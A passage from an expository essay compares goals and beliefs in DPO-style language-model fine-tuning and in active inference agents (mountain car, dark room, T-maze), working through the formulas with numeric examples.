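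Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built a training method on this in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO). They start from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the probability that someone prefers one reply to another depends only on the difference between the replies' rewards. If the difference is 2, people choose the friendly reply 88% of the time. Z is the same for both replies, so it cancels. One can therefore put the log-ratios directly into the formula and adjust the language model until the predicted preferences match the recorded ones. DPO needs neither a separate reward network nor reinforcement learning, and β ln(π/π₀) serves as an implicit reward.

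De Vries and colleagues derive the same method from control as inference. They replace the yes-or-no optimality variable with the observation that one of two attempts ranked above the other. They also calculate that learning from such rankings makes an agent somewhat risk-seeking, up to a bound.

The implicit reward is determined only up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Comparing the two models therefore shows that the friendly reply's reward is 2 higher than the curt one's, but not whether either reply is better than a reply to some other question. The calculation also depends on β, so an observer who wrongly took β to be 2 would find a difference of 4.

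### A prior over replies

Korbak and colleagues' prior is a distribution over what the model will write. The 90% for the curt reply is the probability that the model writes it, and fine-tuning can change that probability without giving the model any new information about the world. The courier's prior of 20% was instead about a traffic jam, which her actions don't affect.

Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model trained to predict their writing should reproduce it about half the time. Developers want the model to represent the misconception and how common it is, but not to assert it in half of its answers. Fine-tuning lowers the probability that the model asserts it. That probability was a fair estimate of what people write, but after fine-tuning it depends on both that estimate and the reward. Anyone who still reads it as a forecast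 of human writing will conclude that the misconception is rarer than it is. The fine-tuned model may still answer correctly when asked how many people believe the misconception, since that is a different prompt with its own distribution over replies.

Dividing a fine-tuned model's probabilities by those of its reference model therefore separates the reward from the model's earlier habits, but it does not separate goals from beliefs, because what the model represents about the world affects both sets of probabilities.

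The formula also describes only a network's output probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues' theorem is about the ratio between the outputs of two networks, although their paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". The theorem does not imply that the fine-tuned network stores the 0.9 and the 2 separately, or that it stores either number at all.

### How close trained models come

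*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) restates the last line of the derivation as the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score, which is exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). Measuring this gap for a real model requires Z. The 2024 paper on twisted sequential Monte Carlo describes how to bound ln Z from above and below by sampling, given at least one exact sample from the posterior.

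Stopping training early distorts the implicit reward. If the first team stopped when the friendly reply had reached 30%, the log-ratios would differ by 1.35 instead of 2. This is a realistic worry because *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping at a chosen distance from the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues compared their method, DPO, with PPO, then the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. A small language model continued film reviews, and the true reward was a classifier's score of how positive the result was. At every distance from the reference model, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the classifier. PPO must have fallen short of the optimum, which is the same for both methods.

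More recent work on problems with checkable answers mostly discusses a loss of variety, which is harder to interpret. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model with little variety in its replies may have matched its target correctly. Under the target π*, the odds between two replies are their odds under the reference model times the exponential of the reward difference divided by β. With β at 0.001, the paper's example of a weak penalty, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. When the rewards are equal, the odds don't change, so a correct answer that was rarer than another correct answer under the reference model stays rarer at any penalty weight.

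Success over repeated attempts is a sharper test. With pass-or-fail rewards, π* raises the probability of every correct answer by the same factor. If the reference model solves a problem 5% of the time, the optimum at a β of 1 solves it 12.5% of the time and is more likely than the reference model to succeed at least once in any number of attempts. Yet *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes a common result in which fine-tuning improves success on a single attempt but worsens it over many. Dymetman cites cases where the trained model does worse over many attempts than the model it started from. A model at the optimum could not do that on its training problems. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because some developers drop the penalty altogether, and a model can do badly on new problems for reasons unrelated to the optimum.

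Dymetman removes these doubts with an example small enough to calculate exactly. The model writes sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, which makes 9 of the 27 correct. The reference model produces a correct sequence 35% of the time. The trainable model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot represent the posterior. With β at 0.1, π* is practically the reference model conditioned on being correct, and spreads its probability over all nine correct sequences. The trained model puts 97% of its probability on one sequence, three zeros in a row. Other settings of the same model come much closer to the posterior, but they score worse on the objective because they are correct less often, and correctness matters most when the penalty is weak.

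A more capable model only partly solves this problem. When Dymetman let the last symbol depend on both earlier ones, the trainable model could represent the posterior exactly, but it still collapsed when trained with a weak penalty. Training first with a stronger penalty substantially reduced the collapse.

Measurements on full-sized models support this. *ARMOR* (2026) tracks two distances during training: KL(π ‖ π₀), which the penalty uses, and KL(π₀ ‖ π), which is large when the trained model has almost stopped giving some of the reference model's replies. Strengthening the penalty sharply reduced the first distance but had much less effect on the second. For pass-or-fail rewards and a weak penalty, the formula for π* predicts the opposite. On a problem that the reference model solves half the time, raising β from 0.05 to 0.1 should leave the first distance at 0.69 and reduce the second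 from 9.3 to 4.3.

In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a much larger penalty weight delayed the collapse of training on mathematics problems but gave substantially lower accuracy. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes this conflict between stability and accuracy to the penalty's form, which counts a shift from wrong to correct answers as distance from the reference model. The paper proposes penalizing only changes in the relative probabilities of the correct answers, which π* leaves unchanged.

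Methods that approximate the posterior by sampling, without changing the network, can come much closer to it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses one that draws a random number of replies from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. At the same average reward, this method's distance from the reference model is at most 0.007 nats greater than the optimum's.

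In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) start with one reply, pick a random point in it and let the reference model rewrite everything after that point. They then accept or reject the new version with a probability that depends on the change in reward and a correction for length. Repeating these steps enough times produces samples from π* for that prompt. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following, the method made fewer errors on average than majority voting over many answers from a DPO-trained model, using the same amount of computation. Faria and Smith observe that a single fine-tuned network has to approximate the posteriors for all prompts at once, and so loses accuracy on each. However, their benchmarks count correct answers and do not measure how far either method is from π*.

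## The mountain car and the dark room: goals as expected sensations

Developers who fine-tune a language model have to supply a reward, even if nobody can find it in the finished model. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel, 2009) describes a simulated agent that was taught, without a reward function, to expect the sensations of success and then acted until those sensations occurred.

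Their test was the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car at the bottom of a valley has to park at the top of the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. The car must first move away from its goal, reversing up the opposite slope to gather speed on the way down.

### How the car learned what to expect

Friston and colleagues first described where they wanted the car to be with a bell-shaped probability distribution centred on the parking place. They then added artificial forces to the valley that depended on the car's position and speed, and optimized them until a car drifting through the valley would, in the long run, follow the desired distribution. In this altered valley, a car with no engine rolls up the left slope, back down and on to the hilltop.

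The agent spent 16 trials there with its engine switched off. On each trial, a random push knocked the car away from the hilltop, and the artificial forces brought it back. The agent's model included the pushes and the correct form of the equations of motion, so the agent only had to learn the strength of the forces. By the end, its estimates were roughly right.

For the test, Friston and colleagues removed the artificial forces, switched on the engine and stopped the agent's learning. The agent still predicted the motion it had experienced in training, so it expected a force to carry it up the left slope but sensed none. The engine command continually changes to reduce the gap between predicted and sensed motion, so the engine supplied the missing force. The car reversed up the left slope, ran down through the valley, climbed to the goal and stayed there with a small continuous push against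 gravity. A simulated wind made almost no difference because the engine cancelled it.

Any expected motion can serve as a goal in this scheme. In a simpler demonstration, the agent expected to move along a Lorenz attractor, the looping path of a chaotic system. Anything left alone in its environment would come to rest, but the agent drove itself around the loops.

### Where the goal came from

The agent has no reward function, but the experimenters' bell curve serves the same purpose. Friston and colleagues grant that one could say they did all the hard work when they built the altered valley, but they reply that the agent itself never has to optimize a policy: "it is us that have desired states in mind, not the agent."

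This is a fair account of who did what, but it limits what the experiment shows. The 16 trials count only the agent's learning, which came after the search for the artificial forces. Finding forces that bring the car to the hilltop is already most of the control problem. The experiment shows that an agent can robustly pursue a goal it receives as an expectation, but not that anyone can get goal-directed behaviour without specifying the goal. Friston and colleagues argue that in nature nobody specifies one, and that the only desirable states are those a creature can keep returning to.

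Designers have continued to supply the goals. Two years later, *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* gave a mountain-car agent a cost function directly. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, report that researchers who test active inference on reinforcement-learning tasks commonly treat the reward signal as the observation the agent prefers. They add that how to specify preferences has received hardly any attention.

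The trained car's goal is stored in the parameters of the artificial forces, which look like beliefs about physics. An observer who knows the real valley can subtract it from the agent's model and find the forces that lead to the hilltop, much as dividing by the reference model recovers a language model's implicit reward. Without knowing the real valley, the observer cannot tell whether the hilltop is the agent's goal or the agent mistakenly believes that the valley pushes cars uphill. If Friston and colleagues had let the agent keep learning during the test, it could have corrected its model of the forces and thereby lost the goal.

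### Revising a prediction or acting on it

Whether an agent revises a prediction or acts on it depends on the precision (inverse variance) of the prediction and of the sensory signal. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a 2016 paper on fatigue and depression, applies the usual Bayesian formula to bodily states:

new estimate = prior + (sensory precision / (prior precision + sensory precision)) × (reading − prior)

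Suppose an animal has a prior of 37 °C for its body temperature, with a precision of 100 (a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees). Its sensors read 35 °C, with a precision of 1 (a standard deviation of 1 degree). The estimate moves by 1/101 of the two-degree gap, to 36.98 °C. This leaves an error of 1.98 degrees between the estimate and the reading, which the animal can remove only by shivering or finding somewhere warmer. If we swap the precisions, the estimate moves by 100/101 of the gap, to 35.02 °C. Almost no error remains for action to remove, so the animal does little to warm itself.

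High precision only delays the revision. If each estimate becomes the prior for the next reading, a hundred independent readings of 35 will bring even the first animal's estimate down to 36. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* therefore holds the prior fixed, so the readings only drive the correction, which is proportional to the prior's precision times the distance from 37. The body tolerates much more variation in blood pressure than in blood oxygen, so the prior for blood oxygen is more precise and a deviation from it produces a more vigorous response.

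A prediction of favourable sensations that an agent holds fixed in this way is called an optimistic prior. The car's expectations had the same role, and Friston and colleagues tested the effect of lowering the precision of those expectations. At the original precision, the car rocked back and forth until it had more than enough momentum. At lower precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and at the lowest it stopped resisting gravity. Friston and colleagues suggest that dopamine may encode this precision in the brain, which would help to explain why people with Parkinson's disease have trouble moving.

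### The cost to perception

If the thermometer is right, the animal that estimates its temperature at 36.98 is wrong by almost two degrees. Similarly, the car withstood the wind because it did not expect any, but for the same reason it did not perceive the wind. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, use the 2009 experiment as an example of optimistic priors. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Wanja Wiese, they say that such agents need "systematic misrepresentations of the environment" to act well.

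If active inference is right about how people move, the same difficulty arises in every voluntary movement. To lift an arm, a person has to predict the sensations of a rising arm while it is still at rest. Precise evidence that the arm is at rest would correct the prediction and prevent the movement. *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions* (Brown, Adams and colleagues, 2013) proposes that the brain lowers the precision of sensory signals during movement, which is called sensory attenuation. In the paper's simulation, an agent with strong attenuation produced the force it predicted. As the attenuation weakened, the movement shrank and then failed.

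The drawback is a less certain perception of outside forces. Brown and colleagues connect this with an experiment in which people feel a force and then try to reproduce it. People press harder when they press directly on themselves than when they use a robot to apply the force, as if their own push felt weaker. People with schizophrenia show less of this illusion and match the force more accurately.

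The simulation reproduces the illusion almost exactly, but an older theory also explains the basic effect. In that theory, the brain predicts sensations from its own motor commands, and a force feels weaker when the actual sensation closely matches the prediction. Brown and colleagues reply that people also become less sensitive to touches applied by an experimenter, including some up to 400 milliseconds before the movement begins. Predictions based on motor commands cannot easily explain this reduced sensitivity.

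Modellers limit the damage in two ways. They confine it to the duration of the movement, after which sensory precision recovers, and they restrict which predictions drive action. In the account reviewed in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action*, the motor cortex sends the spinal cord predictions about the state of muscles and joints, and reflexes move the body to match them. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* extends this to internal organs through autonomic reflexes, but notes that reflexes are not enough, since an animal also has to find food. A reflex circuit in the brainstem or hypothalamus can then keep its fixed prediction of 37°C while other parts of the brain estimate the actual temperature.

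Some recent models completely separate beliefs from preferences. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) distinguishes a prior about the body's state, which is a belief, from a preference about what the agent will observe. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (2026) uses a simulated forager to show the problem with a rigid prior about the body's state. When such a prior dominated the forager's estimate of that state, more precise bodily signals could not change its behaviour through that estimate. They helped only if the part of the model that plans actions also used them directly.

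### The dark room

If creatures act to reduce surprise, it is unclear why they don't find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen. Critics have raised this dark-room problem against both active inference and predictive processing, the broader theory that the brain's main task is to minimize errors in its predictions.

In the mountain car problem, the valley floor is the equivalent of the dark room, since a car without an engine comes to rest there. The trained agent leaves because it predicts a motion that it doesn't feel there. It reduces its current prediction error and never compares places by how predictable they would be. The dark-room objection is much stronger against an agent designed to plan its future so that prediction is as easy as possible.

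*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on a model as well as on the sensations. Suppose a cave-dwelling animal expects darkness 99% of the time and another animal expects it 5% of the time. In a room that is always dark, the signal has zero entropy for both. But each observation of darkness has a surprise of 0.01 nats for the cave dweller and 3.00 nats for the other animal, which can lower its surprise by leaving.

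This answers the simplest version of the objection, but people still raise it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith restated it in a recent book, and a 2026 review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* replies to him with the same point about models.

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) explains why hunger alone would not drive a creature that minimizes prediction error out of the room. Someone lying in the dark can accurately predict that they will get hungrier and then die, so hunger creates a lasting prediction error only if they keep expecting to be fed.

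Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, say that creatures have this kind of expectation. An animal's model may keep predicting adequate blood glucose during a famine, and the growing prediction error drives the animal to forage. This does not explain curiosity, because a well-fed creature could still stay in the dark room. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, derive curiosity from long-term planning with expected free energy, which favours actions from which the agent learns.

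### Desires under another name

In the 2012 conversation, Thornton, the information theorist, worries that a theory that allows any expectations will fit any behaviour. Thornton imagines four surprise-minimizing camera robots at a football ground when a pink elephant walks onto the pitch. The first crashes into a barrier trying to get a sharper view of the pink blob. The second expects pictures to consist of blobs and does nothing. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag with the texture it expects, and the fourth, which understands football, flees.

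Friston answers that evolution or a designer would keep only the robot with the lowest average surprise in its environment. Clark, the philosopher, objects that someone first has to specify the robot's job and the period to average over, since the same wood supports many kinds of animal. Friston concedes that it is a tautology to say that creatures frequent unsurprising states, but says the theory's content lies in explaining how they do so, including why they need perception.

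Sun and Firestone compare the appeal to expectations with a famous weakness of behaviourism. B. F. Skinner said that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky replied that reinforcement explains nothing if it can account for every action. Sun and Firestone fear that "we dance because we predict that we won't stay still" has the same problem. Klein, commenting on their article, adds that a theory can fit all of the behaviour and still be wrong about how brains produce it.

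Van de Cruys and colleagues respond that ordinary explanations are just as circular, since "people give to charity because they want to" doesn't explain much either. They also say that the precision of predictions is partly innate and comes partly from habit and from parents and peers, so a hunger striker's convictions can temporarily outweigh the expectation of food. They argue that the theory makes definite predictions once researchers have specified an organism's body, niche and initial expectations. But much of the explanation then comes from the initial expectations, as it came from the bell curve in the case of the car.

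In a second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone (2020) argue that the theory covertly relies on desires. A prediction is optimistic only if it matches what the agent wants. An ascetic might want a day of solitary meditation, and someone else a feast with friends. They also add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it satisfies every expectation about the body. Most people would still leave, so the theory needs further expectations about friends and hikes, which begin to look like a list of the person's desires.

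For body temperature, this charge is weak. A physiologist can measure the set point without asking what the animal wants, and natural selection can explain why it is 37°C. The ascetic is a harder case, because we would normally infer the expectation of solitude from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. To avoid circularity, researchers would need to measure or change the expectation independently. Van de Cruys and colleagues cite placebo experiments in which experimenters alter people's confidence that a treatment will work, and their relief changes with it. This is the right kind of evidence, but it concerns pain rather than a taste for solitude.

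Sun and Firestone's other argument, about pessimistic predictions, is more damaging. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much and asks their friends to stop them. If they put the probability at 90%, drinking too much has a surprise of 0.11 nats and restraint has a surprise of 2.30 nats, so an agent that acts to reduce surprise should drink too much. If they were instead 90% sure of restraint, the same rule would keep them from drinking too much. Precision cannot explain why people resist the first prediction and carry out the second, since they can be equally confident of both.

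Van de Cruys and colleagues hold that precise predictions about one's own bodily movements are in a special position to cause action. This explains why an investor who predicts a stock-market crash doesn't try to cause one. It explains the drinker's case less well, because the drinker's prediction is about their own movements. They also say that an agent's model includes expectations about when to act on a prediction error and when to revise the prediction. With such expectations, the drinker could treat one prediction as a plan and the other as a warning, but an agent that has them is again distinguishing its goals from its forecasts.

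## The T-maze: planning by expected free energy

The mountain car responded only to the gap between the motion it expected and the motion it sensed. *Active inference and epistemic value*, a 2015 paper by Karl Friston and colleagues, introduced an agent that can also plan ahead. It scores several plans by their expected free energy, which combines how well a plan meets the agent's preferences with how much the agent expects to learn from it. Because this agent stores its preferences apart from its model of the world, it is a good test of the claim that active inference merges goals with beliefs.

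### The maze and the three matrices

The standard example is a T-maze, and *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version. One arm contains food and the other gives a shock, and the food is equally likely to be on either side. The agent has two moves, and on each it can go left, go right or go down to a cue that shows which side the food is on. An agent that enters an arm stays there and observes the same thing at the second step as at the first.

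Three arrays of numbers, usually called matrices, define the agent:

| Matrix | Contents | Example from the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | In the left arm, with the food on the left, the agent observes food with probability 1 |
| B | The probability of each next state, given the current state and the action | From the left arm, every action leads back to the left arm |
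| C | The log-preference for each observation | 3 for food, 0 for either sign at the cue, −3 for a shock |

Only the differences between the entries in C matter. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) treats such entries as utilities and converts them to preferred probabilities by taking exponentials and rescaling them to sum to 1. Here the results are 90.7% for food, 4.5% for each of the two signs and 0.2% for a shock. The logarithm of each preferred probability is the corresponding entry in C minus 3.10.

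The agent uses only A and B to perceive. Before it moves, it believes the food is equally likely to be on either side, and reading the sign makes it certain which side is correct. The agent uses C only when it plans. It gives each plan π a probability proportional to exp(−G(π)), where G is the expected free energy. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes this distribution as a prior over paths. As observations arrive, the agent also considers how well each plan explains them. In Torresan and colleagues' version, it does this by also subtracting the plan's variational free energy in the exponent.

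### Two ways to split the score

For a single future step, expected free energy is

G(π) = Σ Q(o, s | π) [ ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s) ]

Q is the agent's forecast of states and observations under the plan, which it computes from A and B. P̃ is a biased version of the model that combines the preferred observations with the ordinary posterior, so P̃(o, s) = P̃(o) × Q(s | o, π). Putting this into the formula gives

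G(π) = −Σ Q(o | π) ln P̃(o) − Σ Q(o | π) KL( Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π) )

The first term is the average surprise of the forecast observations, measured against the preferences. The courier's 0.93 and 1.85 nats were surprises of this type. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far an observation would move the agent's beliefs, and its average is the expected information gain. Because this term is subtracted, an informative plan has a lower G and is therefore more probable.

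Information gain also equals the entropy of the forecast observations minus the entropy they would still have if the agent knew the state. Writing H for entropy and substituting this gives the other common form:

G(π) = KL( Q(o | π) ‖ P̃(o) ) + Σ Q(s | π) H( P(o | s) )

The KL divergence is now the risk, which measures how far the agent's forecast is from what it prefers. The remaining term is the ambiguity, which measures how uncertain the agent would be about its observation even if it knew the state. A sign that is always right has no ambiguity and provides 0.69 nats of information about the food. A sign that is right only 75% of the time has an ambiguity of 0.56 nats and provides 0.13 nats.

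All of this assumes that the agent knows A and B. If it has to learn them, Torresan and colleagues include two further terms, which lower G for plans that would help the agent learn about either matrix.

### Why the agent visits the cue

Suppose the agent plans recursively, scoring its first move on the assumption that it will respond in the best way to whatever it then observes. For simplicity, we compare −G, so higher is better, and drop the constant of 3.10 per step, which is the same for every plan.

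| First move | Preference, step 1 | Information, step 1 | Preference, step 2 | Information, step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter an arm blind | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Visit the cue | 0 | 0.69 | 3 | 0 | 3.69 |

An agent that enters an arm blind has equal chances of food and shock, which average to 0 at both steps. It finds out where the food was, but it can't leave. An agent that visits the cue finds out just as much and can use that information. If the agent picks its first move with probability proportional to the exponential of these scores, it goes to the cue 91% of the time.

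The information term makes no difference to this choice. Without it, the cue route still scores 3 and the other route 0. The term is 0.69 for both routes, because both end with the agent knowing which side the food was on. The two values would still be equal with a less reliable sign, because entering an arm at the second step would reveal whatever the sign had left out. An agent maximizing ordinary expected utility would also go to the cue, because the information there helps it find the food.

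The information term changes behaviour when the agent would learn more from one plan than from another and the extra information outweighs what it would lose in preferred observations. Suppose the agent knows where the food is and has one move left. It can either eat or look into a box at a coin that has nothing to do with the food. Looking at the coin is worth 0.69, so an agent with a log-preference of 3 for food eats. If the log-preference is only 0.5, the agent looks at the coin, which an agent that maximizes expected utility would never do. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only information about the kinds of observation that the agent has preferences over, so that it would have no reason to look at the coin.

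The term also matters when the agent plans only one step ahead, as Wilson and colleagues' agent does, and so can't foresee that reading the sign will lead to food. The agent still goes to the cue, because Wilson and colleagues calculate an information gain of one bit (0.69 nats) there and zero in the arms. In the maze above, an arm and the cue would tie at 0.69 nats. The calculations differ because they represent being in an arm as a single hidden state, from which food or shock follows with equal probability, so observing food tells the agent nothing about its state. In the version above, the food's side is itself a hidden state, and observing food reveals it. Where the agent expects to gain information therefore depends on which facts the modeller represents as hidden states.

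### When the agent maximizes reward

The original scheme scores complete sequences of actions, such as "cue, then left", rather than planning recursively, and it calculates each step's information gain from the agent's present beliefs. With three actions and two steps there are nine sequences, and in this maze all nine score 1.39, so the agent has no reason to prefer the cue. The sequence "cue, then left" leads to food only half the time, because the agent cannot make its second move depend on the sign. The scheme also counts the information twice, because it ignores what the agent will have learned at the first step.

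This is an example of a general result. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) shows that in partially observed problems, the standard active inference scheme can match the actions that solve the Bellman equation when it plans one step ahead, but not when it plans further ahead. The recursive scheme, known as sophisticated inference, can match them over any finite number of steps.

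In a fully observed problem, expected free energy is the risk, the KL divergence between the forecast and preferred distributions over states. The risk is zero when the two distributions match, so minimizing it is different from maximizing reward. With the preferred probabilities above, certain food has a risk of 0.10, whereas food 90.7% of the time, with a shock once in about 450 steps, has a risk of zero. Sajid and colleagues likewise describe a reward maximizer as trying to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an active inference agent tries to spend time in proportion to its preferences. Da Costa and colleagues show that this conflict disappears when the preferred distribution puts all its probability on the trajectories with the highest reward. Multiplying every entry in C by a large number has nearly this effect.

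### Is the model of the world biased?

Millidge and colleagues base their charge that active inference biases its model of the world on a comparison of its objective with that of control as inference. For one step of a plan, with the true transition probabilities held fixed, the quantities to minimize are:

- Control as inference: −Σ Q(s | π) ln P(O = yes | s, π) + ambiguity
- Active inference: −Σ Q(o | π) ln P̃(o) − information gain

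The leading term in each framework rewards success. Active inference also gives the agent a reason to seek informative observations. Control as inference has no such term, so its agents explore only by varying their actions at random. Millidge and colleagues trace this difference to how each framework represents the goal. Control as inference uses a likelihood (the probability of "yes" given the state), while active inference uses a prior over observations. By Bayes' rule, the likelihood divided by the probability of the observation equals the posterior divided by the prior, and the average logarithm of that ratio is the information gain.

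To check this, they construct a variant of active inference that puts the preferences in the likelihood P(o | s). The information gain disappears, and the objective becomes identical to that of control as inference in a fully observed world. They say active inference loses a degree of freedom in this variant, since the likelihood now holds the preferences instead of predicting observations.

The two objectives are more similar than this suggests. Millidge and colleagues say active inference lacks the ambiguity term, but the term appears in the risk-and-ambiguity form of the same score. If the terms for success agree, the two objectives differ by the entropy of the forecast observations, which only active inference rewards. In the first step of the T-maze, this entropy is 0.69 for every move.

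The charge of bias also fits the T-maze agent less well than it fits the mountain car. The car's goal was stored in false beliefs about the forces in the valley. In the T-maze, A gives the true probability of every observation, and the biased joint distribution P̃(o, s) appears only in the formula for scoring plans. If an engineer swaps the 3 and the −3 in C, the agent will read the sign and walk into the shock, but its beliefs about the maze will be the same. Similarly, an agent that learns new values for A or B keeps its old preferences. Wilson and colleagues say that active inference preserves the classical separation of beliefs and desires, with beliefs in the posterior over hidden states and desires in the prior over observations. They are right about this agent, because its beliefs and preferences can change independently.

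One forecast does depend on C. To predict, before it moves, whether it will end up with food, the agent has to average over its own plans, which its preferences have made more or less likely. It would put the chance at 95%, which is correct because it acts on those same plans. The 90.7% in P̃ is a separate number with a different use, whereas the courier who promised punctual delivery had only one number for both purposes.

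### Where the information term comes from

Supporters of active inference often present curiosity as a consequence of the theory, whereas other approaches add an exploration bonus by hand. In the usual argument, as Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) reconstruct it in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, an agent that minimizes free energy must also choose its plans by minimizing free energy, so the only consistent prior is that it will pick the plans with the lowest future free energy. This argument needs a definition of future free energy, and Millidge et al. dispute that expected free energy is the natural one.

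Their alternative keeps the ordinary formula and averages it over the observations the agent forecasts. They call the result the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = Σ Q(o, s | π) [ ln Q(s | o, π) − ln P̃(o, s) ]

FEF differs from G only in its first logarithm, which contains the belief after the observation instead of the belief before it. Subtracting the information gain from FEF gives G. FEF is also an upper bound on expected surprise, just as variational free energy is an upper bound on present surprise. G lies below the expected surprise whenever the agent's posterior is accurate, so an agent can lower G by widening the gap between G and the expected surprise it was supposed to approximate.

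Millidge and colleagues conclude that minimizing free energy into the future discourages exploration, because FEF penalizes information gain. This penalty appears when the preferences are in the likelihood, as in their derivation. If the preferences apply to observations, as in C, the two posteriors in FEF cancel and leave only the average surprise, so information gain is neither penalized nor rewarded. In the T-maze, the penalty would reduce the scores to −0.69 for an arm and 2.31 for the cue. The agent would still visit the cue but would never look at the coin.

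They also propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence between a truthful forecast and a biased one. It has the same information term as G. With an accurate posterior and preferences over observations, it reduces to the risk alone, so the agent no longer avoids ambiguity. To compute it, the agent keeps a truthful model for perception and makes a temporary biased copy for planning, which separates goals from beliefs more explicitly than the original version of active inference does. Millidge and colleagues recommend this partly because an agent with only a biased model would struggle to make the accurate predictions that planning requires.

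*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) defends the link to ordinary free energy with a theorem. The paper adds to the generative model a prior for preferred states and "epistemic priors" that favour informative plans. The variational free energy of this enlarged model equals the average G of the plans plus a penalty for changing beliefs. An agent that minimizes this free energy therefore tends to choose plans with a low G, using the same procedure as for perception. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in a later paper of the same title, add experiments in which the epistemic priors led agents to seek information. When actions had uncertain results, inferring policies that respond to events worked better than inferring fixed plans.

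The theorem shows that expected free energy can be written as variational free energy, but not that every agent that minimizes free energy will be curious. The curiosity comes from epistemic priors that the modeller chose in order to produce it, so Millidge and colleagues' objection is still valid on this point.

An observer who inspects only C would learn the agent's preferences over outcomes but miss its interest in information, which is part of the scoring rule. Sajid and colleagues stress that a plan has informational value even for an agent with no preferences. If every entry in C were zero, the T-maze agent would still move to find out where the food is.

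### When an unfamiliar plan looks like a good one

Torresan and colleagues tested how the choice of preferences affects an agent that has to learn B. The agent starts in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and has to reach the bottom right. It makes four moves, so it has 256 possible plans, of which six succeed. A "hard" preference puts almost all the probability on one tile, while a "soft" one spreads it over the tiles according to their distance from the goal. With "goal shaping", the agent gets a different target for each step, which marks out a route. Without shaping, the final goal is the target at every step. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents for each of the four combinations, for 200 episodes each.

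All of the agents with hard, shaped goals succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft, shaped goals, some agents still failed occasionally after the main learning phase had ended at around episode 17. Agents without shaping learned more slowly, and their success rate fell sharply at around episode 50 before recovering to at least 60% in most episodes. Those with soft goals were on the goal tile 15% of the time and those with hard goals 14.2%. (An agent that succeeded every time would be there for one step in five, or 20%.)

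The unshaped agents did worse partly because their scores favoured plans that fail. Suppose the preferred probability is 0.92 for the goal tile and 0.01 for each of the other eight. A successful plan passes through three other tiles, with a risk of 4.61 each, and then reaches the goal with a risk of 0.08, for a total of 13.9. If the agent has hardly tried a plan, it might predict that all nine tiles are equally likely at every step. The risk of that plan is 1.91 per step, or 7.6 over four steps, so it scores better than the successful plan.

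The entropy of the forecast causes this. If the agent counted only average surprise, the untried plan would score 16.4 and the agent would prefer the successful one. But a KL divergence subtracts the forecast's entropy, which lowers a plan's risk when the agent is unsure where it will end up. Torresan and colleagues call this an implicit drive to explore, and it does lead agents to try neglected plans and learn what they do. It also makes the score they describe as a plan's instrumental value depend on the agent's ignorance as well as its goal. Shaping removes the problem because the right plan then matches its target at every step, for a total risk of about 0.3.

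Two other parts of the design limited the damage. First, an untried plan explains the agent's observations poorly, which lowers the plan's probability. Second, the agents chose the action with the highest total probability across all the plans that had it as the next step, rather than following the single most probable plan. The six successful plans together were usually enough to favour a move right or down.

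Shaping also had a drawback. The agents with hard, shaped goals settled on one route and learned less about the rest of the grid, while the unshaped agents eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this could make the unshaped agents more robust if something blocked a path, but they did not test this. They also compare hard and soft goals to sparse and dense rewards, and conclude that specifying a preference distribution is effectively the same as designing a reward function.

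### Staying alive with and without a preference for it

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares an active inference agent with one that has no preferences. Both live in a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Every step uses one unit of energy, and an agent that runs out dies. Food appears and disappears at random, and an agent can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. The active inference agent prefers all states equally, except that it gives a very low probability to having no energy.

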